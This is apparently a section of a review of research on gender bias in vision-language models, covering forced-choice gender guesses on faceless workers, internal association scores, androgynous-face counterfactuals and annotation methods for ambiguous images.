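### Guessing the gender of faceless workers

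In their study of faceless and obscured workers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested models on the kind of image a filter would discard. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 60 pictures for each of the 15 occupations, and a human annotator rejected every picture with visible gender markers. The researchers then tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

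The table shows how often each model guessed "male" for eight of the occupations when it had to choose between male and female.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
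| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

These shares are not error rates, because the pictures have no correct answers. If the pictures were photographs of randomly chosen American hairdressers, a model that always answered "male" would be wrong for 92% of them. The most accurate answer would be that the picture doesn't show the person's gender, but the question didn't allow that answer.

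The question also changed which gender was favoured in some cases. When LLaVA-1.6 only had to describe what the person was doing, it called 27% of the hairdressers female and 8% male, but when it had to choose a gender, it guessed "male" for 97% of them. A forced choice is therefore a poor guide to which gender a model would mention unprompted.

Occupational stereotypes don't fully explain the guesses either, since every model guessed "male" more often for cleaners than for pilots. Details of the pictures may be partly responsible. If the generator gave many of the cleaners broad shoulders, one annotator could easily have missed this. Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not report how a group of people would label the same figures. Such a comparison would help show whether the models guess "male" more often than people do.

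#### Measuring associations inside the models

The researchers also looked for gender associations inside the models. A model of this type divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. LALS, short for Latent Association Leaning Score, measures whether a patch lies closer to female words such as "mother" or to male words such as "father". The researchers convert the patch's numbers into the same form as the model's embeddings of those words, find the k words with the highest cosine similarity, and compute

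LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ).

Here t is the patch, ℓ is the layer, and g is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male word. The researchers set k to 20, so a patch with 14 female and 6 male words among its nearest 20 scores (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. A negative score means the picture leans male.

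In ten scenes without people, the average score was 0.001, so LALS doesn't detect gender in every image. Shuffling the gender labels on the words removed 98% of the signal.

The score leaned male in every layer for firefighters and construction workers, and female in every layer for nurses and makeup artists. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the final layers, and the models' combined guesses were mostly "male". The researchers found no occupation for which the score leaned male inside the models but the guesses were mostly "female".

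Two interventions suggest that the signal in the middle layers affects the answer. The researchers removed a single "gender direction" from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, and the model's "female" guesses for nurses fell from 65% to 30%. When they added a female direction in the middle layers, its "female" guesses for three other occupations rose from about 22% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

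The paper's title says that the models "suppress" female representations. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers haven't found which parts of the model are responsible for the late fall, or tested how much the scores depend on the method of converting patches into a form comparable with words. That method is unlikely to have failed generally in the late layers, however, because the male signal didn't fade there. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder fall, so this training probably strengthened the pattern but did not create it.

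#### Changing the colour of the clothes

The researchers also edited pictures of construction workers and nurses, changing only the colour of the hat or the scrubs. A pink hat reduced the male signal for construction workers by about half. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. These are changes in LALS, and the paper does not report whether the models' guesses also changed.

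The test shows that a picture without a face can still contain gender cues. An annotator may see no sign of gender in blue scrubs, while the model associates blue with women less strongly than it does pink. Researchers who want images without gender cues should therefore vary the clothing as well as hide the face.

#### Which people the test leaves out

The results come from images with missing gender cues, so they are weak evidence about people whose cues are visible but conflict. A model that guesses "male" for a florist whose face isn't visible may respond quite differently to a florist with a beard and a dress. The results are even weaker evidence about non-binary people, because both the forced choice and the word lists include only two genders.

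Evidence from real photographs is also limited. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used only ten photographs of construction workers and ten of medical staff. For construction workers, the scores rose and fell across the layers much as they had for the generated images (a correlation of 0.90). The match was weaker for medical staff (0.64) and could be due to chance.

### Androgynous faces

Tests of vision-language models with visibly androgynous people appear to be uncommon. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) include a small one in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. For their main study, they used an image model to change only the race and gender of the face in 48 photographs of people at work, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They then asked vision-language models to estimate the person's income or education.

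For the pilot, the researchers made versions of the face in each of 12 photographs: a man's, a woman's and an androgynous one for each of three racial groups. This gave 36 pictures of men, 36 of women and 36 with androgynous faces. They kept the image model from changing hair, make-up, facial hair or accessories so that it could not add stereotyped cues.

The models gave almost identical education estimates for androgynous and women's faces, but their estimates for androgynous and men's faces differed by about a quarter of a level on a four-level scale. Salary estimates for androgynous and men's faces differed by about a quarter of a bracket out of six, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.47. The salary gap between men's and women's faces was smaller and could be due to chance. A study that tested only men's and women's faces would have missed the larger salary difference.

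The design avoids the problem of a missing correct answer because the researchers didn't ask the models to guess anyone's gender, and instead compared their answers about different versions of the same photograph. But the pilot used only 12 photographs, and its description doesn't mention any check that observers saw the faces as androgynous. Hair and clothes from the original photographs may also have made some of the people look like men or women. Chen and colleagues call the pilot exploratory and stress that it concerns gender presentation, not identity.

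### Ways to keep unclear images

#### Recording doubt

An "unknown" option lets annotators avoid guessing, but it helps only if researchers keep the images labelled "unknown" and report results for them. Two separate options would be more useful, one for people whose gender cues are hidden and one for people whose cues conflict, because a model may fail on the two groups for different reasons.

Researchers can also report results separately for images on which annotators agreed and images on which they disagreed. PHASE already allows this. Its annotators split two to one on almost 1,900 people, so if a model is about 80% accurate on that group, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

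However, three annotators are too few to identify clear-cut images reliably. If 80% of observers would call the person in an image a woman, three randomly chosen annotators have a 51% chance of all saying "woman" (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and a 1% chance of all saying "man". About half of such images would therefore be classed as clear-cut. With ten annotators, the share would fall to 11%.

#### Rating femininity and masculinity

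Annotators can rate how feminine and how masculine a person looks instead of choosing a category. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) used such ratings in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, a study of how people judge an AI manager with a face. They first had 152 people repeatedly choose which of two blurry variants of a face looked more like, for example, a competent female manager. They then averaged the chosen variants to make the manager's face.

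The 1,348 participants in the main experiment often disagreed with the intended labels. Some found the "male" face relatively feminine, and some found the "female" face relatively masculine. The researchers therefore sorted the faces by each participant's own ratings. A face counted as feminine if its femininity rating was higher than its masculinity rating, masculine if it was lower, and ambiguous if the two were equal.

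This approach suits research on perception, because a participant's reaction depends on how that participant sees the face. But turning the ratings back into three categories loses much of the information in them. A face rated barely more feminine than masculine goes in the same category as the most feminine faces. A face rated low on both scales and a face rated high on both are equally "ambiguous", although the first has few gender cues and the second has strong ones that conflict. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they keep both ratings.

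The timing of the ratings matters too. Han and colleagues collected the ratings at the end, after the manager had supposedly decided who would get a bonus. Participants judged feminine faces more trustworthy, but some may have rated the face as more feminine because they already trusted the manager. In an image set for testing models, annotators can avoid this problem by rating the pictures before anyone sees the models' output.

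A third scale, for how non-binary a person looks, would probably be less useful because ratings of real people on it would be hard to interpret. In the text experiment by Wan and colleagues, attributes that participants rated as likely for non-binary people also tended to get higher ratings for women and for men. Few attributes were rated highest for non-binary people, and the differences were seldom significant.

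#### Judging similarity without categories

In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) avoided gender labels in the annotation task itself. They showed 1,645 annotators sets of three faces and asked which person looked least like the other two. The annotators made 638,180 choices about 4,921 faces.

The researchers then trained a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers that predicts these choices. The similarity of two faces is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For faces i, j and k, the probability that an annotator picks k as the odd one out is

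P(k) = exp(sim(i, j)) / [exp(sim(i, j)) + exp(sim(i, k)) + exp(sim(j, k))].

If the similarity of i and j is 2 and the other two similarities are 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72), or 58%. In a fuller version of the model, each annotator also has a set of weights that show how much that person relies on each number.

The basic version needed 22 numbers per face. To find out what the numbers meant, the researchers sorted the faces by each number in turn and asked other annotators to describe the pattern. One number corresponded to "male" and another to "female", although nobody had mentioned gender in the original task. Others corresponded to age, ethnicity, face shape, facial hair and baldness.

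Unlike a label, these numbers reflect how typical of its gender people consider a face. In another collection, male and female faces that observers had rated as more typical of their gender scored higher on the relevant number. A researcher could therefore plot a vision-language model's errors against both numbers without discarding unclear faces or setting a cutoff for "male".

The annotators also differed from one another. When the researchers randomly swapped the annotators' weights, prediction accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%, where guessing would give 33%. A classifier could also use the weights to distinguish annotators by nationality, with an AUC between 86% and 88%. An average over one group of annotators may therefore not reflect how people elsewhere see the same faces.

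However, Andrews and colleagues did use gender categories to choose the faces. To get a varied set, they sampled equally from 56 groups defined by inferred ethnicity, age and binary gender expression, which may have made gender more prominent in the comparisons than in a random set. The faces are all of adults seen nearly from the front, with little covering their eyes, so the method has not been tested on the hidden and distant figures that make many everyday images ambiguous. It also required far more labelling than usual, with about 130 judgements per face where most labelling projects collect three or fewer.
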